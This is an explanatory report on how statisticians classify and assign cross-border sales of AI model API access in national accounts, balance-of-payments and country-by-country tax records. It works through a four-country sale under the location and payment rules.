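# Measuring AI's economic output when services cross borders through model APIs

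## What an API sale of AI is and which records it enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models and sell the use of them over the internet. A single sale can involve a buyer in one country, a company that sends the invoice in a second, a head office in a third and a data center in a fourth. Governments measure economic activity country by country, so statisticians have to decide who exported the service, who imported it and whose output it was. Their decisions affect gross domestic product (GDP) and trade figures. Tax authorities face a related problem when they check where a multinational group reports its profits.

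Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16,956 million in the three months to September 2026, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In 2023, its first year of commercial sales, its revenue was $41 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Four quarters like the latest one would bring in about $68 billion, or roughly 0.06% of a world economy that Klyuev and Tebrake, in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, put at $114 trillion. This share overstates what Anthropic itself adds to output, because much of its revenue pays for computing. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion out of $16.3 billion of revenue, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files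 to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

### What labs sell

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the two products that bring in most of a lab's income. The first is access to a model API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model that someone else runs and get answers back. The buyers are mostly firms that build AI into their own software or use it to automate their work. Labs usually charge them per million tokens, where a token is a short word or part of one. The second product is a finished application, such as a chatbot, for which people and companies pay a monthly or annual subscription per user. Less commonly, a lab licenses its models to another company, which uses them directly in its own services, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's.

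According to Franzen, usage-based sales, which include API access, made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion. Metered fees and subscriptions are both market transactions, so official statistics can in principle capture them. Free use involves no payment, and *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that the standard accounts do not show it explicitly as household consumption.

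### From request to invoice

Suppose an insurer's claims software uses a lab's model to summarise a customer's letter. The software sends a request to an internet address run by the lab. The request contains the letter, an instruction and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. The lab's servers check the key and pass the request to a data centre with spare capacity, where specialised chips run the model and produce the summary one token at a time. The servers send the text back, usually within seconds, and log the number of input and output tokens.

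Suppose the lab charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens then costs 0.6 cents plus 0.75 cents, or 1.35 cents. A million such requests cost $13,500.

The insurer pays for its requests through a periodic bill or with credit bought in advance. The company that invoices it, called the billing entity, may be in a different country from the lab's head office. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, already work this way. Several billing centres in Luxembourg invoice for cloud services although the companies have neither their headquarters nor their cloud-related intellectual property there, according to a consultation draft of the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*.

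The billing entity passes the money on within its corporate group, and the lab then pays for computing. Carpinelli and colleagues note that several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centres and buy their computing from cloud companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has since started to bring in its own dedicated infrastructure. Cloud companies commonly charge by the hour of chip time or under a negotiated contract with a minimum annual spend, so the lab's computing bill does not change with each request the insurer sends. The cloud company uses what the lab pays it to cover electricity, staff, buildings and equipment.

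Some customers buy through a reseller and never deal with the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also resell its models, as Rijo describes, so the insurer might pay one of them, which keeps a cut. Anthropic books the customer's full payment for such resales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

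The insurer will seldom know which country the chips were in, and the invoice, which shows who paid whom, need not show where the computing was done. The provider may not know either, because cloud companies move work between data centres as demand changes. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts gives this as a reason why statisticians struggle to locate the service. Most estimates that Carpinelli and colleagues found put about half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States, so a request could easily be processed in another country.

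### Value added and GDP

A lab's contribution to GDP is its value added, not its revenue. Value added is the value of the lab's output minus its intermediate consumption, the goods and services it buys to produce that output.

Suppose a cloud company that buys no inputs sells computing to a lab for 30. The lab sells API access to a software firm for 50, and the software firm sells an app to households for 90. All of them are in one country, and there are no taxes. The three invoices add up to 170, but value added is 30 at the cloud company, 20 at the lab and 40 at the software firm, for a total of 90. GDP is the sum of value added over all of a country's producers, plus taxes and minus subsidies on products, so in this example it is 90. This equals what the households spent, because sales between producers cancel out.

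If the software firm and its customers are instead abroad, the first country has a GDP of 50, all of it exported. The second country's GDP is 90 of household spending minus 50 of imports, or 40. The world total is still 90, but the split between the two countries depends on where statisticians place the lab.

The rules for this arithmetic are in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the global standard for measuring how much a country produces, who earns the income, what they consume and invest, and how much wealth they hold. Each country's statistical office or central bank produces the figures. Central banks and finance ministries use them to set policy, and Klyuev and Tebrake warn that out-of-date measurement can mislead these policymakers. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation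 and Development (OECD) coordinate the standard.

### Residence and the balance of payments

In economic statistics, trade is a transaction between residents of different countries. In the sixth edition of its balance of payments manual, the IMF treats each unit as a resident of the economy where it has its "center of predominant economic interest". Nationality and ownership matter little. A unit with little or no physical presence, such as a billing entity with an address and almost no staff, is a resident of the country where its owners incorporated or registered it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as the parent company's place of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office, so the parent company is a US resident.

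If a US lab sells API access to its own subsidiary in Ireland, the sale counts as international trade. The subsidiary's resale of that access to a bank in Dublin is a domestic Irish sale, even though the model, the brand and perhaps the chips are American.

The balance of payments records transactions between a country's residents and the rest of the world, including trade, income and borrowing. Services sold to non-residents are entered as credits, or exports, and services bought from them as debits, or imports. Compilers also try to identify the partner economy, the country on the other side of the transaction. API sales mostly fall under computer services, a category that also includes software and cloud computing. The statistical office or the central bank compiles the balance of payments, depending on the country. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis produces both the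 balance of payments and GDP.

The balance of payments and GDP need to agree because they count the same exports and imports. When a balance of payments compiler reassigns an API sale from one exporting country to another, the GDP figures for both countries have to change too.

### The country-by-country report

The third record is a tax filing called the country-by-country report. The OECD and the G20 group of large economies introduced it in 2015 as part of a campaign against profit shifting, in which a multinational books profits in low-tax countries where it does little business. A large group reports its revenue, profit, tax, employees and assets for each country where it operates. The parent company normally files the report with its own tax authority, which passes it to authorities in other countries under exchange agreements.

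Tax officials use a multinational's country-by-country report to judge risk. If a subsidiary with six employees declares a billion in profit, they may want to ask why. The report was not designed to measure output or trade, has no line for API sales, and does not show where the customers are. But it lists a group's profits and employees together for each country, which neither GDP nor the balance of payments can do for a single company.

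### Which edition of the rules

Both statistical standards have recently changed, as IMF (2025) announced when it released the new balance of payments manual.

| Record | Older standard | New standard | Target for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | 2008 SNA | 2025 SNA, adopted 5 March 2025 | 2029–30 |
| Balance of payments | Sixth edition of the manual (BPM6), 2009 | Seventh edition (BPM7), released 20 March 2025 | 2029–30 |

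No country is obliged to meet the recommended window. In *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, Harper and Bese Goksu (2025) expect EU members to start publishing on the new basis in 2029 and accept that other countries will move at their own speed as money and skills allow. Some have yet to adopt the 2008 SNA or BPM6 and must do that first. The IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026), a set of slides from January, keeps the same target.

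Most GDP and trade figures available in late 2026 therefore still follow the old rules. The new rules differ considerably for API sales. BPM6 does not specifically mention cloud computing, so compilers have had to classify it using general principles. BPM7 and the 2025 SNA each cover it in a chapter on digitalisation. The 2025 SNA also makes AI a separate type of software, which affects how a trained model counts as an asset. During the changeover, two trading partners may follow different editions, so a gap between their figures for the same sale may come from the rules as well as from bad data. This timetable does not apply to the country-by-country report, which is based on tax law.

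### The four-country sale

The draft guidance on cloud computing contains an example that fits API sales well. It has a customer in country A, a data centre in B, a headquarters in C and a billing entity in D. The money moves in three steps:

- **Customer in A → 100 → billing entity in D**
- **Billing entity in D → 100 → headquarters in C**
- **Headquarters in C → 60 → data centre in B**

The service takes a shorter route:

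- **Data centre in B → computing → customer in A**

The customer pays 100, but the three payments add up to 260 because D passes the full 100 to C, and C sends 60 of it to B to cover the cost of running the data centre. C keeps the remaining 40.

In the guidance, a subsidiary of the headquarters owns the data centre, as it would at a large cloud company, so the same managers can set the price for both buyer and seller. If a lab rented its computing instead, the last payment would go to an unrelated firm at a negotiated price, which would make the 60 easier to trust as a measure of what the computing was worth.

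The guidance also barely covers the model. A cloud company sells mainly the use of machines, and the machines are in B. A lab also sells the use of a model that may have cost billions to train. Headquarters staff trained it, perhaps on machines in yet another country. Statistical rules and company contracts can differ on whether the 40 left in C is a return on that model or profit that the data centre earned in B. This report uses the same sale, with its payments of 100, 100 and 60, as the running example of recording under each set of rules.

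## Classifying the sale: which kind of service, from which industry

In the four-country sale, the customer in A pays 100 for a model's answers. Compilers have to decide what the customer bought before they can work out which country earned the money. They use three classifications: the balance of payments sorts transactions by kind of service, the United Nations' Central Product Classification (CPC) divides everything an economy produces into much finer product classes, and the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) sorts producers by their main activity. A wrong choice usually leaves total trade unchanged but misstates what the country trades.

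### Why an API sale is a computer service

The IMF's *Services Account*, a draft of the services chapter in BPM7, sorts services into 17 headings by type, not by seller, so a bank that sells pension services abroad exports pension services. A model API sale belongs under computer and information services, where it matches at least two entries in the list of computer services. The first is AI systems, with examples including virtual assistants, chatbots and image recognition. The second is cloud computing, which means computing, storage, software and related services that customers access over a network, on demand and with measured use. The IMF accepts that the entries can overlap, but the sale is recorded as computer services under either one.

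The IMF treats AI as a special type of software because software controls the system, even though an AI service also needs chips and data. A machine with a built-in model is still classified as a good.

Chatbots are harder to classify because the IMF also has an entry under information services for chatbots that give summarised information or translations in reply to questions on a wide range of topics. A subscription to a general-purpose assistant could therefore go under either computer or information services. Two trading partners could classify it differently, though their totals for the heading that combines the two would still match. A sale to an insurer that calls a model from its own claims software is easier to classify, since the insurer uses the model as a component of a program.

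An API payment does not appear to belong under charges for the use of intellectual property, even though the customer benefits from the lab's intellectual property. That heading covers payments to use patents, trademarks and other results of research or marketing, and payments to reproduce or distribute software, books or films. A licence only to use software falls under computer services. In the IMF's example, a person who loads a software package onto one computer has a licence to use it, while a manufacturer that pays to put the software on the computers it makes has a licence to reproduce it. An API customer gets less than either of them because the model stays on the seller's servers.

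Business services differ from computer services in what the client receives, so accounting done entirely over the internet is still accounting. The IMF classifies it under professional and management consulting, and the International Trade Administration's *Trade in Services Data*, which sets out the US categories, lists it under "other business services". A lab that sells plain API access supplies neither accounts nor legal advice, though a customer may use the model to produce both.

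### One model, two industries

The industry depends on who sells the model. According to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, a company that mainly provides access to software whose copyright it holds belongs in ISIC 582, software publishing, even if customers can use the software only online. A company that mainly provides other cloud services, such as rented computing, belongs in ISIC 631, computing infrastructure, data processing and hosting. When a cloud company offers software that someone else developed, the Working Group counts the sale as a cloud service.

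A lab selling its own model is therefore a software publisher, and a cloud company selling the same model is a hosting business. Suppose customers spend 100 with the lab directly and 100 through a cloud company, which pays the lab 80. If statisticians record the cloud company's sales in full, software publishing has output of 180 and hosting has output of 100. If all the customers bought from the lab, the figures would be 200 and zero. An analyst who measured the AI industry by software publishing alone would see it shrink whenever customers moved to a cloud company, even if they used the model just as much.

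Classifying companies by their main activity can also obscure which ones develop models. A cloud company that trains its own model and sells it as a sideline stays in ISIC 631, so its model sales are counted there with its income from renting out machines. In the United States, which has its own industry classification, the Bureau of Economic Analysis identified data processing and hosting as the main industry producing cloud services.

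### How the national accounts define AI

The 2008 SNA did not mention AI. The definition for the 2025 edition comes from *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, an endorsed guidance note from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts. The note describes AI as a "computer program operating a system capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction", modelled on how people recognise, reason and communicate.

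The note's drafters argued that AI already fell within computer software but deserved to be visible there. They made seven recommendations:

- widen the definition of intellectual property products, which had covered only knowledge, to include AI systems
- add the definition of AI
- create an asset class for computer software including AI systems, with AI as an "of which" item, and move databases to a separate class with data
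- leave the cost of producing training datasets out of the value of AI that a company builds for itself, and count it under data, so that nobody counts it twice
- treat recurring data services that an AI system needs as intermediate consumption
- give AI its own groups, classes or subclasses in the CPC
- consider clarifying where AI belongs in ISIC

The IMF's draft chapter contains the wider definition of intellectual property products almost word for word. The drafters saw less need for a new industry category, because existing software and consulting firms did much of the AI development and AI seemed to them more like a new product line than a new line of business.

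The "of which" item will be of limited help in measuring API sales because it belongs to a list of assets. It shows what companies have invested in AI systems, including the models that labs train for their own use. Customers who pay per token are buying a product, and only a product or trade classification can list those sales separately. The definition is also broad. The note's examples of AI include film recommendations, self-driving vehicles and automated investment advice, so even a complete AI total would cover much more than the models that labs sell.

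### No separate product or trade line

The team revising the CPC did not adopt the recommendation on product classes. The UN Statistics Division's *Overview of the proposed main changes introduced in the revised CPC* (2023) attributes this to AI becoming ubiquitous in software products. CPC 3.0 instead mentions AI in the notes to two existing subclasses, application service provisioning (83152) and online software (84392), though it does add a new group for data.

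An API sale could be classified as either online software or application service provisioning. The UN Statistics Division's *CPC, Version 2.1* defines online software as software meant to run online, other than games. It defines application service provisioning as renting out software from a central, managed computing system, and the revised notes for that subclass will also mention cloud services. The choice can affect the industry figures. In an older European structure, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *5829 Other software publishing* lists online software as a product of publishers, while the same office's *6311 Data processing, hosting and related activities* lists application service provisioning as a product of hosting companies. The draft notes that Qian (2024) presented in *CPC Ver. 3.0 Explanatory Notes* also give AI as an example under research and development services. That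 subclass would suit a lab's contract research but not its token sales.

Trade statisticians use a more detailed list of services called EBOPS (Extended Balance of Payments Services), which links the broad headings of the balance of payments to the fine classes of the CPC. In *Towards EBOPS 2026*, Muryawan (2024) outlined plans to revise computer and information services, add a product for data and databases, and stay close to the new CPC, but included no line for AI. The new list is part of a revised manual on services trade, and the WTO's *Services Trade Statistics Academy* scheduled training on it for October 2026 for compilers in developing economies. A planned change in EBOPS 2026 will make it easier to separate intellectual property that buyers acquire as an investment from intellectual property that they use up, which should help with some of the cases below.

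### Five sales

The table assumes a business customer and a seller abroad.

| Sale | Trade statistics | Customer's national accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Metered tokens | Computer services | Intermediate consumption |
| One-year enterprise licence | Computer services | Investment if it counts as a long software licence; otherwise intermediate consumption |
| Right to reproduce a model | Charges for the use of intellectual property | Purchase of part or all of the original, if the customer also takes over distribution and support |
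| Dedicated server contract | Computer services, or equipment bought with a loan | Intermediate consumption, or investment in equipment |
| Bookkeeping agent | Computer services, or professional and management consulting | Intermediate consumption |

The insurer that spends $13,500 on metered tokens for a million requests imports $13,500 of computer services. It pays for the tokens as it uses them and acquires no asset.

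Suppose the insurer pays 120 in advance for a year's access to a model, instead of 10 a month with no commitment. It imports 120 of computer services either way, because BPM7 does not distinguish between long and short licences. In the national accounts, however, the Working Group's cloud guidance counts a software licence of one year or more as investment and a shorter one as intermediate consumption. A year of monthly payments therefore reduces the insurer's value added by 120, while the annual licence does not reduce it, even if the insurer uses the model in the same way.

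Under the stricter test in the 2008 SNA, the customer had to expect to use the software in production for more than one year and had to take on the risks and rewards of ownership. A licence for exactly twelve months could fail the first condition. The Working Group includes such licences for practical reasons, since source data seldom separate them from longer ones and many renew automatically. The second condition is harder for API access to meet, because the customer holds no copy of the model and depends on the lab to keep running it. There is therefore a good case for treating even a long access contract as a service.

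**Right to reproduce a model.** A phone maker might pay a lab for the right to put a copy of a small model on every phone it sells. The payment is a charge for the use of intellectual property. If a bank gets a copy of the same model under a licence only to use it, and runs it for its own staff, the bank imports a computer service. If the lab sells the phone maker all its rights in the model, the payment also counts as computer services, which include sales of software originals.

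The wording of a contract can also affect how a payment within a corporate group is classified. In the four-country sale, the Working Group records the billing entity's payment of 100 to headquarters as computer services. If the billing entity instead held a licence to distribute the model, compilers might record the same 100 as a charge for the use of intellectual property.

Some customers want a model to run on a dedicated server, which they share with no one else. The classification depends on who bears the operating risk of the equipment. If the provider has to replace a failed chip at its own expense, it bears that risk and the customer is buying a computer service. If the customer bears the risk under a long-term contract, statisticians treat the customer as the server's economic owner and the contract as a financial lease, which is in effect a loan to buy equipment.

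Suppose the contract costs 100 a year for three years and the server is worth 270. If the contract is classified as a service, it adds 100 to computer services imports each year. If it is classified as a financial lease, it is recorded as an equipment purchase of 270, a loan of the same amount, and interest of 30 over the three years. None of the 300 then appears under computer services, although any separate fee for housing the server would. Renting a computer without an operator and without taking on the risks of ownership is classified as operating leasing.

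Suppose a company uses an AI agent for bookkeeping. The agent posts entries from invoices and bank records, matches payments and prepares the monthly accounts. The closest existing category is "business process as a service", in which a provider runs a client's payroll, customer service or accounting through a cloud platform. The cloud guidance prepared by IMF staff proposes classifying such services by their main purpose. If the provider mainly offers business advice, strategic guidance or management support, the sale belongs under professional and management consulting. If it mainly offers automated computing that carries out standardised tasks, the sale is a computer service.

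On this test, an agent that posts and matches accounting entries sells a computer service. But the same guidance allows compilers to treat business process services as consulting that uses information technology, because they replace labour, whereas most cloud services replace equipment. Two other rules also favour classifying the sale as accounting. The IMF's principle is that the means of delivery does not matter. Under the previous edition of ISIC, copied in World Of Taxonomy's *6311 Data processing, hosting and related activities*, a supplier that uses computers only as a tool is classified by the service it renders.

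The most workable approach is to classify the sale by what the seller has promised. An accounting firm that uses an agent and delivers finished accounts in its own name sells accounting. A software company that provides the agent and leaves the client to check and approve the books sells a computer service. A problem remains because the IMF test contrasts advice with automated, standardised work, and an AI agent can automate advice too. If the agent also recommends how to cut costs or when to borrow, compilers have to judge which part of the service is the main one.

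How compilers classify an agent affects trade figures as clients switch from people to agents. Suppose a client stops paying a foreign accountant 1,000 a year and pays a foreign software company 200 for an agent that does the same work. If compilers put the agent under computer services, imports of professional services fall by 1,000 and imports of computer services rise by 200. An analyst could mistake this for a fall in demand for accounting. If the client instead keeps the accountant, and the accountant starts paying a lab 50 for API access, the client's purchase still counts as accounting and only the 50 counts as a computer service.

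### The detail that countries publish

The United States comes closest to a usable series. Its quarterly figures show only total computer services, but its annual figures have a combined line for cloud computing and data storage that starts in 2006. The Bureau of Economic Analysis does not collect cloud computing separately in its surveys of services trade. From 2006 to 2024, the combined line rose from 4% to 22% of US computer services exports and from 1% to 22% of computer services imports.

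These percentages show how far computing has moved to remote data centres, but they are poor evidence about AI. The line can include ordinary storage, rented servers and online software, and Anthropic had made its first commercial sales only a year before the series reached 22%. Some API sales may also be missing from the line, since a lab could reasonably report them as software.

Figures for domestic production have had a similar problem. The Bureau first estimated US cloud output from Economic Census product categories, but later found that these also contained unrelated internet and data products, which made its estimates too high. In 2022 it switched to revenue data from a market research firm. The OECD's *Measuring cloud services use by businesses* relies on "cloud-containing product classes", which include other products as well as cloud services.

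Less detail is available in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed member states in September 2025, and about half replied. Those that replied reported difficulty telling one type of cloud service from another and short contracts from long ones. A compiler who doesn't know a contract's length cannot apply the one-year rule for licences or recognise a long-term server lease.

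## Assigning the sale to an exporting and an importing country

Once compilers have classified an API sale as a computer service, they must decide whether it crossed a border and which country to name as the partner economy. The draft guidance on cloud computing, which is the source of the four-country sale, gives the most detailed instructions. IMF staff wrote the guidance with help from Eurostat, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bank of Japan.

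The guidance does not appear to have become final by early December 2026, so the rules below could still change. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts (ISWGNA) prepared the guidance for a global consultation, with questions on whether countries agree with its rules for choosing the partner economy. In January 2026, the group asked the UN Statistics Division and the IMF to revise the process and timeline for consulting on such guidance as needed (ISWGNA, 2026). BPM7 itself came out in 2025 as a pre-edited text, and Channel Africa's *IMF report highlights rising global trade flows but flags data gaps, imbalances* (2026) said the final version was expected later in 2026.

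### Buying from abroad and buying from a local subsidiary

In the simplest case, a customer in country A pays 100 to a company in country B that also does the computing there. Country A records a computer services import of 100 from B, and B records an export of 100 to A.

In the second case, the foreign company has a subsidiary in A that runs a data centre there and bills the customer. The customer and the subsidiary are both residents of A, so the payment of 100 is not international trade. If the subsidiary pays its parent in B a dividend of 40, A records 40 of investment income paid abroad and B records 40 received. The customer gets the same service as in the first case, but A's imports of computer services are zero instead of 100. An analyst who used those imports to measure how much A depends on foreign AI would find no dependence.

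A subsidiary that only resells access, like the Irish one described earlier, does not have this effect. If it keeps 10 of the 100 and pays its parent 90, country A still imports 90.

### A headquarters that bills for a data centre elsewhere

In the third case, the customer in A pays 100 to a headquarters in C, while a subsidiary in B runs the data centre. The headquarters sends the subsidiary 60 to cover its operating expenses. The Working Group describes two ways to record this.

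Its "first-best" approach, which can be called the location rule, assigns the export to the country the service comes from. Country A imports 100 from B, where the data centre is, even though the money went to C. Since B received only 60, compilers also impute a dividend of 40 from B to C, meaning that they add it to the accounts although nobody paid it. They reason that the data centre earned 100 and its owner took 40 of that as profit without declaring it.

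The "second-best" approach, which can be called the payment rule, assigns exports and imports according to who pays whom. Under this rule, country A imports 100 from C, and C imports 60 from B.

The payment rule treats the 60 as the price of a service that the data centre sold to headquarters, while the location rule treats it only as reimbursement for part of the data centre's costs of serving the customer. The Working Group argues for the location rule's treatment because, in its view, a cloud company's data centres are an integral part of its production and not subcontractors.

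The Working Group regards the second-best approach as the most practical, despite its name. It wants compilers to use the location rule only when they have reliable information on where the service came from. They should also make sure that the partner country makes matching entries, because imputing a dividend in only one of the two countries creates a new inconsistency. European Union members may find this easier than most countries, because they already share data and coordinate their statistics.

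### The four-country sale under both rules

The four-country sale adds a billing entity in D, which collects the 100 from the customer and passes all of it to headquarters. The table lists all the current account entries.

| Country | Location rule | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| A (customer) | Imports 100 of services from B | Imports 100 of services from D |
| B (data centre) | Exports 100 of services to A; pays imputed dividends of 40 to C | Exports 60 of services to C |
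| C (headquarters) | Receives imputed dividends of 40 from B | Exports 100 of services to D; imports 60 of services from B |
| D (billing entity) | No entries | Exports 100 of services to A; imports 100 of services from C |

These entries also determine how much the sale adds to each country's GDP. For simplicity, the example assumes that the companies buy no inputs except the services in the table. National income is GDP plus income received from abroad minus income paid abroad.

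| Country | GDP, location rule | GDP, payment rule | National income, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the location rule, B produces 100 and pays 40 of it to C, which leaves B with an income of 60. Under the payment rule, B produces 60 and keeps all of it, while C exports 100 and imports 60, so it produces 40. The choice of rule moves 40 of GDP between B and C without changing either country's income. Each country's current account balance is also the same under both rules: minus 100 for A, plus 60 for B, plus 40 for C and zero for D.

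National income is therefore a more reliable guide than GDP here to which country earns money from AI. But its accuracy depends on the 60 that headquarters sent B. If headquarters had sent 80 instead, national income would be 80 in B and 20 in C under both rules, and the imputed dividend would be 20.

Total trade changes more than GDP does. World exports from this one sale are 100 under the location rule and 260 under the payment rule. If headquarters billed the customer directly, the payment rule would give 160. Under that rule, a lab that moved its invoicing from C to D would therefore raise world exports of computer services by 100, even if its customers sent no more requests.

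Country D would also look like a large AI exporter, with exports of 100 that add nothing to its GDP. In practice a billing entity would probably keep a small fee. If it kept 2 and passed on 98, D's GDP would be 2 and C's would be 38. The Working Group warns that billing centres can inflate gross trade in this way and asks countries to publish which approach they use.

### The separate rule for software and platforms

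The cases so far concern rented infrastructure, such as processing power and storage, on which customers install their own software. The Working Group has a different rule for two other cloud services, software as a service and platform as a service. Software as a service is a complete application that people use over the internet, such as Gmail. Platform as a service gives developers tools to build and run applications without managing the underlying machines.

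For both of these, the partner economy is the country of the direct party to the contract. The Working Group chose this rule because software companies often rent their infrastructure, and their customers seldom know the rental terms or where the infrastructure is, but they do know who the contract party is.

The rule holds even when the customer knows where the computing takes place. In the fourth case, a customer in A signs a contract with a software provider in B and chooses a data centre in A. If the customer pays the provider 100 and the provider pays the data centre 60, country A records services imports of 100 from B and exports of 60 to B, even though all the computing takes place in A.

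A model API fits the software and platform rule better than the infrastructure rule, because the customer does not rent a machine or install an operating system, and the lab decides which chips handle each request. The API resembles a platform in that developers build it into their own programs, and software as a service in that they pay to use the lab's software. Compilers do not have to choose between the two, because the partner economy is the same either way.

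For the customer in the four-country sale, this gives the same result as the payment rule if D both signs the contract and sends the invoice. Country A imports 100 from D. But if headquarters signs the contract and D only collects the money on its behalf, country A should name C as its partner. A compiler who relied on the invoice would wrongly name D.

A customer who runs a downloaded open-weight model on rented chips is buying only infrastructure, so the location rule applies if the compiler has good enough information. Suppose two banks in A each spend 100 on AI that runs in the same data centre in B. One uses a lab's API, and the other rents chips from a cloud company to run an open-weight model. Country A could correctly record the first bank's purchase as an import from D and the second bank's as an import from B.

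The Working Group may also revisit this draft rule as business models develop. It mentions attribution to the infrastructure provider or to the place where data is stored as possible alternatives.

### Data centre, contract party or headquarters

Any of three places could be counted as the exporter. The table shows the four-country sale under each choice. In the last row, compilers treat D as a collector of payments and leave it out.

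| Exporter to A | GDP of B | GDP of C | World exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Contract party in D | 60 | 40 | 260 |
| Headquarters in C | 60 | 40 | 160 |

**The data centre's location** is the best basis for choosing the exporting country if the aim is to record where production happens, because the chips and electricity are in country B. A company also cannot change the exporting country by invoicing from elsewhere. The Working Group accepts this principle and tells compilers to attribute cloud services, when they can, to the place that provides them.

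The principle works less well for AI than for storage. It assigns the whole 100 to B, including whatever the customer paid for the model, even though staff in C may have built it. It also requires the data centre and the headquarters to belong to the same group. If the lab rents its computing from an independent firm in B, that firm has no parent in C to receive a hidden dividend.

A compiler could still name B as the exporter by assuming that the data centre bought the use of the model from C for 40. But B would then export 100 and import 40, so its GDP would be 60, the same as under the payment rule. The dispute over GDP is therefore about what the 40 is a return on.

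**The contract party** is the easiest to identify. An insurer that spends $13,500 on tokens can report who its contract is with, and the seller has the same contract on file, so the two countries have a fair chance of recording each other as the trading partner. But a multinational can choose where to sign contracts for reasons unrelated to production. Eurostat, whose experience the Working Group describes, warns that countries with many headquarters may appear as the main suppliers to the rest of the EU despite having few data centres.

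**The headquarters** typically bears the contract's risks and takes its rewards. It still has to pay for the data centre if customers leave, and it keeps the gain if the price of computing falls. A lab's headquarters has usually also paid for the model. This criterion excludes billing centres, which avoids most of the double counting.

The Working Group finds the idea conceptually appealing but objects that it departs from the principle of residence. A subsidiary in D that signs contracts and employs people is a resident of D, whoever ultimately bears the risk. Risk is also hard to observe from outside, and companies can shift profit by assigning it to a subsidiary by contract, as they do with the ownership of intellectual property.

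For most model APIs, the contract party is the best choice for recording the customer's import, mainly because the customer's country can identify it. This gives the same GDP as the headquarters criterion as long as D passes on nearly all the money. If D kept 30 of the 100, its GDP would be 30 and C's would be 10, and it would matter a great deal whether D had done anything to earn the 30. The case for the data centre is stronger when one group owns both the machines and the model, but compilers still need to know where the request went.

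### Why the location is so hard to find

Customers and even providers often cannot say which data centre handled a request, because cloud companies move work between sites. These companies may also keep copies of the same data in several countries in case one site fails.

Some customers have better information about the location. Users of Amazon's cloud service, for example, may be able to select or identify it in the management console. Privacy law can also narrow the possibilities. Brazil's data protection law restricts transfers of personal data abroad, so some providers keep data centres in the country, while others process data elsewhere under contractual and technical safeguards. A compiler would still need to know which approach a provider had taken.

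Eurostat consulted industry and concluded that the information needed to identify the country that provided a service is often missing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives companies the right to find out where a provider stores their data, but that is not always enough to identify the country. A model API provider, for example, could store a customer's records in one country and run the model in another.

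In Eurostat's survey of September 2025, countries reported serious difficulty gathering data on most cross-border cloud activity. Those that collect some information mainly ask companies directly, often in their regular surveys of services trade, and make little use of business registers, tax records or payment data. Many countries assign the trade according to tax registrations or let the companies they survey report where the supplier is.

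Both practices tend to record the billing country. So do systems in which banks report international payments, because banks know where a payment went but not which country's chips ran the service. Eurostat believes that the resulting errors could be significant and that some recorded imports are really services from a data centre in the customer's own country, but it cannot quantify either. Most of the countries expect their methods to improve, though some worry that a survey detailed enough to capture cloud services accurately would be too complex to run.

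The Working Group's draft questionnaire could help. It includes questions on whether a company knows where its provider's data centres are and whether the billing address is elsewhere, but none on how much of the spending goes to each location. If a company named data centres in Ireland and Singapore, the compiler would have to guess how the spending was split between them.

### How trading partners' figures diverge

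Statisticians can check trade data by comparing mirror figures, which are the exports one country records to another and the imports the other records from it. The two should match. Suppose headquarters in C bills the customer directly, A and C follow the payment rule, and B follows the location rule. B records exports of 100 to A, but A records no imports from B. C also records exports of 100 to A, so the same service is counted as an export by two countries.

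The ONS, the UK's statistical office, compared its 2024 services trade figures with those of 50 partner countries and found differences of £303.0 billion, equal to 47.4% of the services trade between them. The largest difference on the import side was with Ireland, which recorded £30.5 billion more in services exports to the UK than the UK recorded in imports from Ireland. The ONS's percentages imply that Ireland recorded about £44 billion and the UK about £14 billion.

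Telecommunications, computer and information services account for £18.5 billion of the gap with Ireland. The ONS does not give a separate figure for computer services. Mismatched definitions explain only a small part of the overall gap, which is still £25.5 billion when the comparison covers only service types that both countries report consistently.

The ONS figures do not establish billing through Ireland as the cause, but it is a plausible one. Baer and colleagues, in a 2020 IMF working paper that the Working Group cites, found that Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 2% of OECD countries' GDP in 2016 but 53% of their computer services exports. A British company that buys an American product with an Irish invoice might tell a survey that its supplier is American. The UK would then record too few imports from Ireland and too many from the United States.

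The US figures do not fit that explanation very well, because the UK also records £14.0 billion less in services imports from the United States than the United States records in exports to the UK. Discrepancies in other services could be masking an error in the opposite direction. Alternatively, British surveys may miss some purchases, such as subscriptions that households buy from an Irish company. Model APIs can explain little of the gap in either case. Across all 50 partners, the import differences in telecommunications, computer and information services grew by £24.5 billion between 2016 and 2024, but labs had only just begun to sell API access on a large scale by the end of that period.

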